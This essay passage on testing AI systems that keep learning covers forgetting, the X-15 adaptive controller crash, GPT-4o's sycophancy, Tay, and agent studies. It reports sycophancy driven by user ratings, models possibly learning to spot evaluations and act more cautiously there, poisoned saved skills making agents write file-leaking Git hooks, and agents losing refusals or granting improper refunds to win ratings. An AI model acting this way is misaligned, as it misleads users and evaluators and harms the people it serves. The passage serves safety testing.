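Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers cannot assume continuity when they validate software. A slightly thicker steel beam is usually slightly stronger, but a program with one altered character may not run at all. They were writing about software in general, and the scores inside a neural network usually do change smoothly as its weights change. But the vehicle has to turn either left or right, so a small change in a score can abruptly change its direction.

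The order of experience also affects what a system learns. Suppose the simple learner that corrects a fraction $\eta$ of each error has $\eta$ at 0.5 and an estimate that starts at 0. Readings of 10 and then 20 move the estimate to 5 and then 12.5. The same readings in reverse order move it to 10 and leave it there. The effect can be much larger for a vehicle, because what it learns first determines where it goes next. A vehicle that drives on dirt roads for a month before it meets a fallen branch has plenty of evidence that brown ground is safe, but if it meets the branch on its first morning, it may avoid brown ground and never collect that evidence.

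Tests of a learning system must therefore cover sequences of conditions as well as the individual conditions. Ten events that each happen once can occur in 3,628,800 orders. Many of those orders will probably lead to much the same behaviour, but testers cannot know which without studying the update rule.

Copies of the system also diverge as they learn, so testers can no longer combine their results as if they came from one system. The 10,000 copies in Butler and Finelli's example shorten the wait from over a million years to 114 only because they are identical. Suppose that 100 vehicles have learned separately for a month and each then completes 30 clean drives with its learning switched off. The total is again 3,000, but it is now evidence about the fleet's average, which may differ from the reliability of the vehicle a given soldier uses. If 99 of the vehicles were perfect and the other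 failed on 5% of its drives, the fleet would still produce this clean record about one time in five.

### The cost of testing every version

Testers would not need the extra premise if they repeated the full test after every update. At five updates a day, one vehicle would need 15,000 test drives a day. If each drive takes a minute, a single test track would need 250 hours to complete them. A fleet of 100 vehicles that learn separately would need 1.5 million drives a day, while a fleet that shares one model, as Cursor's customers do, would need 15,000. More tests also give a bad version more chances to pass by luck.

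These numbers are a much stronger argument against physical testing than against simulation. A simple simulator could run 1.5 million drives a day, or about 17 per second. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. But they noted that the doubt is then about whether to trust the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the oracle (the means of deciding whether each result is correct). For example, if the simulator contains no dirt roads or dry grassland, a vehicle that avoids brown surfaces could pass all 1.5 million drives.

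The work of retesting already affects what companies build. For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people who develop, assess or study AI systems. Interviewees said that after a round of learning, assessors very often have to recheck the entire system, because checking one part would not show everything the new data had affected. Assessors may not have time to do this before the next round, and they cannot easily schedule the work because they do not know what will trigger the next change. According to the interviewees, this is one of the main reasons organisations avoid systems that learn continuously.

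### When the test changes the system

If the vehicle keeps learning during the test, even the result for $\theta_0$ becomes unclear. Suppose the vehicle updates after every drive. The first drive tests $\theta_0$, the second tests $\theta_1$ and the last tests $\theta_{2999}$. The testers have 3,000 clean drives but only one for each version. For a single clean trial, the exact form of the calculation gives $1 - p = 0.05$, so all they can claim about any one version is that it fails less than 95% of the time.

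The vehicle also keeps what it learned at the test site. It might become very good at the course's bends and obstacles, which would improve its later scores there without making it safer elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises the same concern about repeated evaluations of language models. A model that learns from the tests may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators tend to ask, and answer those more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

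Testers can avoid most of this if they can copy the system. They can switch off learning in one copy to measure $\theta_0$, let a second copy learn in order to study how it adapts, and then delete both. The deployed vehicle never takes the test, so it learns nothing from it. The testers need access to the stored parameters and the learning software, which a company might not want to give to an outside assessor. Copies also don't help if developers keep adjusting the update rule until the versions it produces pass a familiar set of tests, because the tests then shape the system through the developers' changes.

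### Frozen systems also outlive their tests

Freezing a system protects only one of the two assumptions, because the world can change while the parameters stay the same. Brecker and colleagues give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company that used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after its algorithm, which nobody had adjusted to a changing market, overestimated the value of houses the company was buying.

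The interviews, held between August and November 2022, suggest that assessors have no good way to deal with this. One consultant, asked how anyone could know that a system would go on working, replied that "we hope and pray". Existing certificates often last for a fixed period. Under European data protection law, for example, a certificate can run for three years, with yearly checks, provided the system does not change substantially. Brecker and colleagues reject that condition for AI because a model can become unreliable without changing. They recommend that assessors set the period for each system according to how fast its inputs and surroundings change.

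Only four of the 26 interviewees were assessors, and the study did not measure how quickly any assessment became outdated. The study is good evidence that practitioners find validity periods hard to set, but it does not show whether six months or three years is the better choice.

Brecker and colleagues also criticise the common practice of letting static systems onto the market while keeping learning ones out. The criticism is fair where the world changes quickly. In the earlier worn-tyre example, the frozen estimate soon became less accurate than the learning one. Similarly, a vehicle that adapts to snow may keep the failure rate it had in the summer test, while an otherwise identical frozen vehicle does not. Learning gives up the first assumption partly to reduce the harm when the second fails.

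They go too far, however, when they suggest that learning should usually make an assessment more reliable because such systems are meant to improve. The vehicle that learned to avoid brown surfaces was also meant to improve, in that its update rule was reducing a measured error.

A change in the weather affects every copy of a frozen vehicle in much the same way, so testers can repeat the test once for the whole fleet. They can also monitor the weather with thermometers and cameras. But when 100 vehicles learn separately, testers have 100 systems to examine, and the cause of a change in a vehicle's behavior may be a shift in parameters that nobody can interpret.

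### What a snapshot is still good for

A test of $\theta_0$ remains useful after the vehicle has updated to $\theta_{50}$. It can keep a bad starting version from being deployed, and it identifies a version that people can safely return to, at least while conditions stay the same as during the test.

The earlier result also provides a baseline. Suppose testers repeat the 3,000 drives on a copy of $\theta_{50}$ and count 12 failures. If the failure probability were still 0.1% or less, they would expect at most three failures, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in 10,000. Without the earlier result, they would know that the vehicle fails on about 0.4% of drives, but not that it had become worse. The Department of Defense warns that dynamic learning is harder to manage when testers cannot easily repeat earlier tests to measure drift.

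Passing a test of $\theta_0$ does not by itself establish anything about a later version, $\theta_t$. Relying on $\theta_t$ requires a limit on how much the system can change, a guarantee about the update rule, or a new test. This does not mean that the later version is worse, or that nobody can certify a system that learns.

Certification has never depended on test statistics alone. Even with frozen software, civil aviation could not feasibly test for the failure rates it wanted. The industry's guidance, as quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not support one. Certifiers relied on evidence of good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this insufficient, and preferred to design the surroundings so that less depends on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers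 were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure.

People who certify learning systems could take the same approach. They could approve the starting version together with its update rule and the limits on what it may do, and count the test of $\theta_0$ as one part of the evidence. The Department of Defense appears to intend something similar, since its guidebook lists nine methods that can help with dynamic learning, including adversarial testing, further tests after the military has accepted a system, and separate monitors that can override it.

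## How a learning system can go wrong after passing its tests

An update can undo what a test correctly established about an earlier version. Most of the evidence about how this happens comes from laboratory experiments, but three of the cases below happened in use: the crash of a research aircraft in 1967, the suspension of a Microsoft chatbot in 2016 and the withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025. None of them is a clear example of dynamic learning. The aircraft's controller adapted but kept no lasting lessons, Microsoft never explained how much its chatbot had learned, and the ChatGPT update was an ordinary release.

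### Catastrophic forgetting

Suppose one parameter, $w$, sets how hard the vehicle brakes when something moves in front of it. In a rare emergency, such as a child running into the road, $w$ has to be 1. On routine drives, where the moving things are leaves and shadows, it has to be 0. The vehicle leaves the factory with $w = 1$ and passes its emergency test. Each routine drive then produces an error of $w^2/2$, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 changes the parameter to

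$$w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.05\,w_t = 0.95\,w_t$$

Each routine step reduces $w$ by 5% of its current value, so $w$ is 0.51 after 13 steps, 0.49 after 14 and 0.10 after 45. If the vehicle needs $w$ to be at least 0.5 to stop in time, it would pass the emergency test after 13 steps and fail it after 14.

This doesn't show up in routine drives, where performance keeps improving because the vehicle brakes less and less for leaves. Occasional emergencies in the data don't help much. If one step in 100 is an emergency that moves $w$ 5% of the way back towards 1, the other 99 steps pull it down again, and its average value settles at 0.01.

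No single parameter value suits both routine drives and emergencies, but a network can also forget when it has enough parameters to handle both. Suppose a second parameter, $v$, counts only when the camera detects a person, so the vehicle brakes with strength $w$ on routine drives and $w + v$ in emergencies. The values $w = 0$ and $v = 1$ would suit both. But if the vehicle starts with $w = 1$ and $v = 0$, routine drives still reduce $w$ to almost zero, and $v$ doesn't rise without an emergency. In this case, including a few emergencies in the training data would eventually solve the problem, which is why many remedies mix old examples with new ones.

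How much large language models forget during further training varies a great deal. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) collects earlier measurements on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Scores fell by about 2% after two common kinds of further training, done one after the other. In a study of repeated fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), they fell by about 10%, and larger models forgot more. In another study, some models got much worse while others barely changed.

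A system can also lose some abilities while improving at others. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), two models trained on a sequence of tasks gained specialist knowledge but got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension. Testing only their specialist knowledge would have missed the decline.

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, found that catastrophic forgetting depends heavily on how much the changes from fine-tuning overlap with the model's original parameters. This fits the braking example, where the damage came from changing $w$, the parameter that already held the emergency response.

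*A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports experiments that froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and trained the rest on new text. Forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings, the numbers a model uses to score each token as the next one, and specifically in the embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new text. Ordinary training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the others. It therefore only lowers the score of a token that never appears, much as routine drives only lowered $w$.

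The usual training algorithm, Adam, makes this worse because it divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even very small gradients can move a parameter a long way. Adam adds a tiny constant, $\epsilon$, to the divisor. If a typical gradient is 0.000001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the step shrinks to about 1% of what it would be without the constant. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in all seven configurations that trained stably, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Editing the affected parameters afterwards recovered less than 5%, so a team that discovers the loss late would probably do better to restore a saved copy.

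All these results come from the laboratory. The original test could not have revealed the loss, because the tested version had not forgotten anything yet. Repeating the emergency test on a later version would reveal it, as long as testers keep including emergencies that the vehicle has not faced since it entered service.

### Loss of the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, even if it keeps its old skills. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In the standard reference, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare and colleagues measured how well networks learned each new task in a long sequence.

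One mechanism involves units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training shifts a unit's weights until that total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Gradient descent then has no signal for adjusting those weights, so the unit stays off. *FIRE* (2026) lists such dormant units among the possible warning signs, along with weights that grow without limit. Growing weights are a problem because a step of the same size changes them proportionally less. A change of 0.01 is 1% of a weight of 1 but 0.1% of a weight of 10. Raising the learning rate again can restore many of the conditions for learning, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

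Plasticity loss is hard to measure. Dohare and colleagues scored a network on each new task as it arrived, but this works only if the tasks are equally difficult. Otherwise, a falling score may just mean that the tasks got harder. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) instead measures how much a model that has already trained for a long time can still improve on a new kind of data with a fixed amount of further training.

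Laboratory experiments may overstate the danger of plasticity loss. Earlier research switched abruptly from one task to the next, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when conditions change gradually. A vehicle whose tyres wear down over a year would experience gradual change, but one that an army flies overnight from a desert to a snowfield would still face an abrupt switch.

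Loss of plasticity complicates the earlier point that a study of how a system learns stays useful while its update rule is fixed. After two years, the vehicle may learn much less using the same rule, so a grade for adaptability can go out of date along with the performance figures. Testers could only find this in advance by simulating a long service life. Once the vehicle is in service, everyday performance won't show the problem, because an old vehicle on familiar ground has nothing new to learn. But testers could give a copy of the vehicle the same learning exercise every few months, with the same amount of training, and see whether it still improves as much.

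### Adaptation outside the tested conditions

The X-15 accident involved a much simpler kind of adaptation. The third X-15 carried a controller called the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain during flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began a small, rapid oscillation at the edge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small. In the thin air at high altitude, the control surfaces have little effect, so the gain climbs to its maximum. It has to fall again as the aircraft descends into thicker air. If the surfaces become ten times as effective, the gain should drop to about a tenth.

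The system met every requirement in its performance specification over seven acceptance flights, and NASA came to consider it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

Engineers also knew that a large command could make the MH-96 raise the gain when it should have lowered it. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. When a large command pushed them to that limit, the command signal masked the small oscillation that the controller was supposed to detect. On two flights this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

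On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams made his seventh X-15 flight. About a minute after launch, an electric motor in one of the experiments began to arc, which disturbed the electrical system and degraded control of the aircraft. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the aircraft drifted off its heading and, at 230,000 feet, went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The control room had no display of heading, so the controllers did not know the aircraft was off its heading.

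Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive but with a good chance of recovering. Then the MH-96 began to oscillate, and the oscillation kept the gain from falling as the air thickened. The control surfaces swung back and forth as fast as they could move, and the aircraft pitched more and more violently until it experienced more than 15 times the force of gravity. It broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, killing Adams.

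Investigators have disagreed about what caused the spin. The accident board blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more weight on the electrical disturbance and on ground control, which had clear signs of a malfunction and did not abort the flight. But both accounts blame the adaptive controller for the break-up. Barshi and colleagues add that Adams had apparently forgotten to switch it off when he changed to manual control, and that switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

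The acceptance flights could not have shown what the MH-96 would do in a dive out of a hypersonic spin, because nobody had flown such a dive. Later flights revealed the underlying fault, but the aircraft kept flying with it. During the accident, a gain that stayed high while air pressure rose would have been a warning, but anyone on the ground would have had only 17 seconds to act on it.

The MH-96 adjusted its gain to the conditions of the moment and did not get worse with experience, so a new unit would presumably have behaved the same way in that dive. The accident therefore provides evidence about adaptation beyond tested limits but little about slow drift. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control, but calculating a rate would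 require a count of such flights.

### Faulty feedback

The controller misinterpreted a signal that was sound in principle, but sometimes the signal itself rewards the wrong thing, as when Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls. The best-documented case involving a large public is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update was a discrete release of a frozen model, not online learning, but it is relevant here because users' reactions helped to train the model.

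OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update made one of its models noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

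Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.88 to 0.72. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the people who rated it never asked for that.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, much the same kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the other results.

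OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Unlike forgetting, this fault was already present when the testers examined the model, and a suitable test could have found it. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its pre-launch checks did not include a sycophancy evaluation. A system that kept learning from the same ratings after deployment might also become more sycophantic, without a launch at which an expert could object. To detect this, its operators would need a measure that does not depend on user approval, such as whether the model still contradicts people who are plainly wrong.

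### Hostile data

If users supply the feedback, some may do so in bad faith. If an attacker controls 5% of the readings used by the simple learner that estimates wheel slip, and makes each of them 20 units too high, the estimate will be one unit too high on average. If the system rejects any reading more than four units off, the same attacker can shift the estimate by only 0.2 units.

The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. *Tay (chatbot)* records that Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist and abusive. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Many people concluded that users had taught it to be racist.

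The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong by learning is fairly weak. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, who wrote the company's apology, did not say how the attack worked. Many believed that users had typed "repeat after me" followed by phrases that Tay both repeated and added to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase requires no learning, since a frozen program can echo what someone types. If Tay later used the same phrases with other people, unprompted, that would be evidence of learning. Some of its other replies were nearly identical, which suggests that programmers had written them in advance.

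Microsoft had prepared Tay with stress tests, filters and user studies but made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. If the vulnerability was that Tay repeated text on command, one tester could have found it by typing an insult after "repeat after me". If Tay instead learned from its many users, testers would have needed to simulate hours of hostile conversation and then check how it treated a new user.

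*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically in a programming project) that sends files containing local settings to an outside address. The agent saves the procedure as standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the usual hooks, and the agent writes one that leaks their files.

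Each of the 25 trials had 21 tasks. An attacker wrote nine of the tasks, in three groups that alternated with groups of related harmless tasks. The last three tasks were also harmless and ran in a new session. Mao and colleagues wiped everything between tasks except the saved skills, so any lasting change had to come through those skills. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into the new session.

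The agents had been safe on those harmless tasks without the saved skills, which Mao and colleagues checked when they built the trials. A test before deployment would therefore have correctly found the agents safe on these tasks, but that result would no longer have applied after they learned. Measuring usefulness would not have helped much, because learning made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations. The evidence was in the skill files, which people can read, and in the results of repeating the harmless tasks with the current skills loaded.

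The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Mao and colleagues tested three kinds of vulnerability, chosen because an earlier search had found that they worked, and every agent ran on the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. The experiment shows that an attack can outlast the attacker's access, but not how often one would succeed against a deployed product.

Agents can also pick up hostile material without a hostile user. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects. They then had agents turn the projects into tools for themselves. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the instructions told it to assess the project's safety first. A test before deployment could have found this weakness, since it was present from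 the start, but the harm would begin only when an agent came across such a project.

### Erosion of safety training

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues found that some agents lose some of this caution even when nobody attacks them, a problem they call misevolution. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow. All their experiments took place in the laboratory.

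The researchers also tested models whose weights had changed through training on coding problems the models had set themselves. Every model became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. In two models tested every ten steps over a 200-step run, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards repaired little of the damage. In one model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. Another agent, which operated a computer, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but it did neither after training on tasks matched to its own failures.

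Memory alone could have a large effect. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote summaries of the strategies that had helped. Given those summaries, the same model refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

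The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for more than 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, though a team watching customer ratings would have thought the agent was improving. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

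The evidence for tools is less direct. Shao and colleagues had agents build a tool for one task and reuse it in a second, more sensitive one, and on average 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. But they designed each of the 25 cases around a known type of vulnerability, and this figure is not a comparison of the same agent before and after it changed.

Their workflow experiment shows that a system can become less safe even if its model doesn't change. A program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on coding tasks, and chose to make three attempts and combine them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step favoured detailed answers, so one attempt that complied could outweigh two refusals. This may explain part of the fall. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three refuse only $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, of the time. Attempts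 by the same model are not independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck.

Later work makes the memory result more convincing. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless tasks, without changing the models' weights. Every model then carried out more harmful requests than before on all three safety tests, though some of the 21 increases were small.

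Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the longer prompt was to blame, since models sometimes follow their training less closely when they have more to read. They replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web tasks that each model carried out:

| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
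| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the memories was mainly responsible. The proposed explanation is that memories of harmless work record how to get things done but rarely when to stop. A memory of how to light a stove is useful in a kitchen, but it can also make an agent more likely to light one when someone asks it to start a fire. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless on its own.

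This explanation suggests that agents should remember their refusals too. When Zhao and colleagues added some refusals to the agents' memories, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also began to refuse harmless ones. When the memories instead included harmful tasks that the agents had completed, safety fell further than with harmless memories alone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since tested for harmful change through memory and tools, separately from deliberate attacks. An ordinary safety test would miss most of this because a new agent's memory is empty. Testers could learn more by first letting a copy work through a few weeks of simulated tasks. After deployment, they would have to repeat the refusal tests with the agent's current memory loaded, and include harmless requests to check whether it has become too cautious. A monthly check might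 be enough for the gradual decline that Shao and colleagues found in self-training, but it could come too late for an agent like the customer-service one, which went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds.

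## Testing each update before it takes effect

A system that acts on each change immediately can do harm between checks, however frequent they are. An update gate is a check that a changed version must pass before it acts. A gate makes learning during use more like a series of small releases, and testers have to decide how thoroughly to examine each one.

### From a copy to the whole fleet

Suppose an army has 100 vehicles that share one model, and branches have just trapped one of them. A full gate has six steps:

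1. The update rule changes a copy of the model, while all 100 vehicles keep driving with the current version.
2. The software freezes the copy, so that every later result refers to one fixed candidate.
3. The candidate repeats the tests that earlier versions passed, known as regression tests.
4. The candidate runs beside the current version on real drives. It receives the same camera images and chooses a course, but only the current version steers. Engineers call this shadow mode.
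5. Five vehicles drive with the candidate for a trial period.
6. The army either promotes the candidate to all 100 vehicles or rolls the five back to the old version.

Deciding how many old tests to repeat after an update is hard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change, but repeating every test after every update is expensive. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes recording each piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact configuration it came from and a list of what it depends on. A change would then invalidate only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, a new map format would invalidate the route-planning tests but not the braking tests.

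This is sensible for parts that engineers can separate, but it saves less testing when the weights of one large network change, because almost every test result may depend on those weights. Srivastava describes the scheme as a proposal that nobody has validated empirically.

Shadow mode would probably expose the habit of avoiding brown surfaces. On the first dirt road, the log would show the current version driving straight on while the candidate chose a detour. But shadow mode cannot show where the detour leads, because after the junction the candidate receives pictures of the road that the current version took. The candidate is therefore never tested on the consequences of its own choice.

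The five trial vehicles do face those consequences. If each makes 20 drives a day, a fault that spoils 10% of drives would cause about ten failures on the first day. A rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% is much harder to detect. After 30 days and 3,000 drives, the army would expect six failures instead of three. But a version that had not got worse would still produce six or more about 8% of the time.

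Rolling back is quick if each vehicle keeps the old version on board, but it restores only the model. Any map entries the candidate made remain, as do its recordings, and the next candidate could learn the same bad behavior if it is trained on them.

### The problem of repeated tests

Suppose the gate requires 3,000 clean drives, which a version that fails on 0.1% of drives completes about 5% of the time. One such version is unlikely to get through. If the update rule proposes 20 of them, however, the chance that at least one passes is

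$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

At five updates a day, that could take just four days. The danger comes mainly from versions close to the limit. A version that fails on 0.2% of drives passes about one time in 400, so the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is only about 5%.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, set one error allowance $\alpha$ for the system's whole life and divide it among the tests. In the simplest form of their method, which they call Dejavu, test number $k$, counting from zero, receives

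$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{(k+1)(k+2)}$$

These shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, because each fraction equals $\frac{1}{k+1} - \frac{1}{k+2}$ and neighbouring terms cancel. After $n$ tests, the gate has used $1 - \frac{1}{n+1}$ of the allowance. The chance of at least one wrong approval is at most the sum of each test's chance of one, so it stays below $\alpha$ however many tests the gate runs.

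A smaller allowance demands a longer clean record. With 5% for the whole life of the system, these are the clean drives that each candidate would need to show a failure rate below 0.1%:

| Test | Share of the allowance | Chance of a wrong approval | Clean drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 2.5% | About 3,700 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 0.83% | About 4,800 |
| 3rd | 1/12 | 0.42% | About 5,500 |
| 20th | 1/420 | 0.012% | About 9,000 |
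| 1,000th | 1/1,001,000 | 0.000005% | About 16,800 |

The number of drives needed grows slowly from test to test because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The thousandth test needs less than five times as many drives as the first, although its allowance is about 500,000 times smaller.

When a candidate is promoted, Dejavu also passes that test's allowance on to the next test. This does not weaken the lifetime guarantee, because a correct promotion is not an error and a wrong one means the guarantee has already failed. During an unbroken run of promotions, the allowance for each test therefore settles near 65% of $\alpha$ instead of shrinking towards zero.

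All this assumes that the developer cannot tailor candidates to the test data. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that developers who reuse one set of test cases can gradually learn its peculiarities from the results. They learn less if the gate reports only "pass" or "fail" instead of exact scores. Ten tests can then produce at most 1,024 different sequences of results, far fewer than with exact scores, and a statistician can allow for all of them.

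### Judging a candidate that has never driven

Testing a candidate directly requires letting a possibly unsafe version drive thousands of times. Dejavu avoids this by training the candidate in a simulator. The gate then estimates how the candidate would have performed, using only data from real drives by the version already in service.

The estimate relies on importance weights. Suppose the current version chooses between a track and a field of rubble partly at random, and takes the track on 80 of 100 drives. Damage occurs on four of those 80 drives and on two of the 20 across rubble. The candidate would take the track 40% of the time and the rubble 60%. Each track drive therefore counts 0.4/0.8, or half, and each rubble drive counts 0.6/0.2, or three times. The estimated damage for the candidate is

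$$4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 3 = 8 \text{ drives in } 100$$

compared with six for the current version. The candidate has not moved, but the army has a fair estimate of how much worse it would be.

If the current version never crosses rubble, there are no drives to reweight. The weights also multiply across decisions, so a drive with ten such choices of rubble would count 59,049 times. Dejavu caps the combined weight, but when the cap takes effect, it makes the estimated damage too low, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too high. Tangri and Calliess therefore discourage large differences between the candidate and the current version, and provide a way to check how much weight the cap has removed. The method suits many small changes better than one large one.

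Another useful feature is that testers can look at the result after every drive and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In an ordinary test this would be cheating, since each look gives a bad version another chance to pass. Dejavu's test works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost will be below the limit $m$. If drive $n$ has a cost $Y_n$ between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, the gambler's capital changes from an initial value of 1 according to

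$$K_n = K_{n-1}\left(1 + \lambda\,(m - Y_n)\right)$$

If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, these bets cannot make money on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is then at most $\alpha_k$, no matter how often anyone checks it. With an allowance of $\alpha_k = 2.5\%$, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 40.

With a limit of 0.1% and the largest possible bet, 3,700 clean drives would raise the capital from 1 to 40, the same number of drives as in the direct test. But one failure would reduce the capital to zero. Dejavu bets at most half as much, so a failure removes at most half the capital, but it needs about twice as many clean drives to reach 40. It needs more data still if it reweights drives or if the candidate's failure rate is only slightly below the limit.

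Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard zones, and a character crossing a small grid with icy tiles. They trained candidates in simulators that were deliberately too optimistic. The "real" environments were also simulations. Each method had 20 training runs per task. The total allowance was 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first version was unsafe.

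Dejavu stayed within its guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An older method with a similar test was also safe but barely improved. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit. A fourth method trains cautiously and deploys every version without a test. It stayed safe, but only after the researchers had tuned its caution to each environment.

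Twenty runs are a weak check on a 10% allowance, because a method that broke the limit in exactly 10% of cases would still show no violations in 20 runs about 12% of the time. The guarantee depends much more on the proof than on these runs, and the proof has conditions that a vehicle in the field may not meet. The real environment must not change, and each drive must be independent of the others. The candidate also cannot learn from the current version's drives, because the gate uses them for testing. For example, a vehicle that got stuck this morning could not use that drive to build its next candidate.

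"Safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit, so a rare disaster is acceptable if everything else goes well enough.

### Acceptable changes that add up to a worse product

A fixed limit stops a system from getting worse beyond a certain point. Many gates instead compare each candidate with the previous version and accept a small loss, because requiring a clear improvement in everything would block most useful changes. These small losses can add up over many updates. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep when it occurs across a series of trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last.

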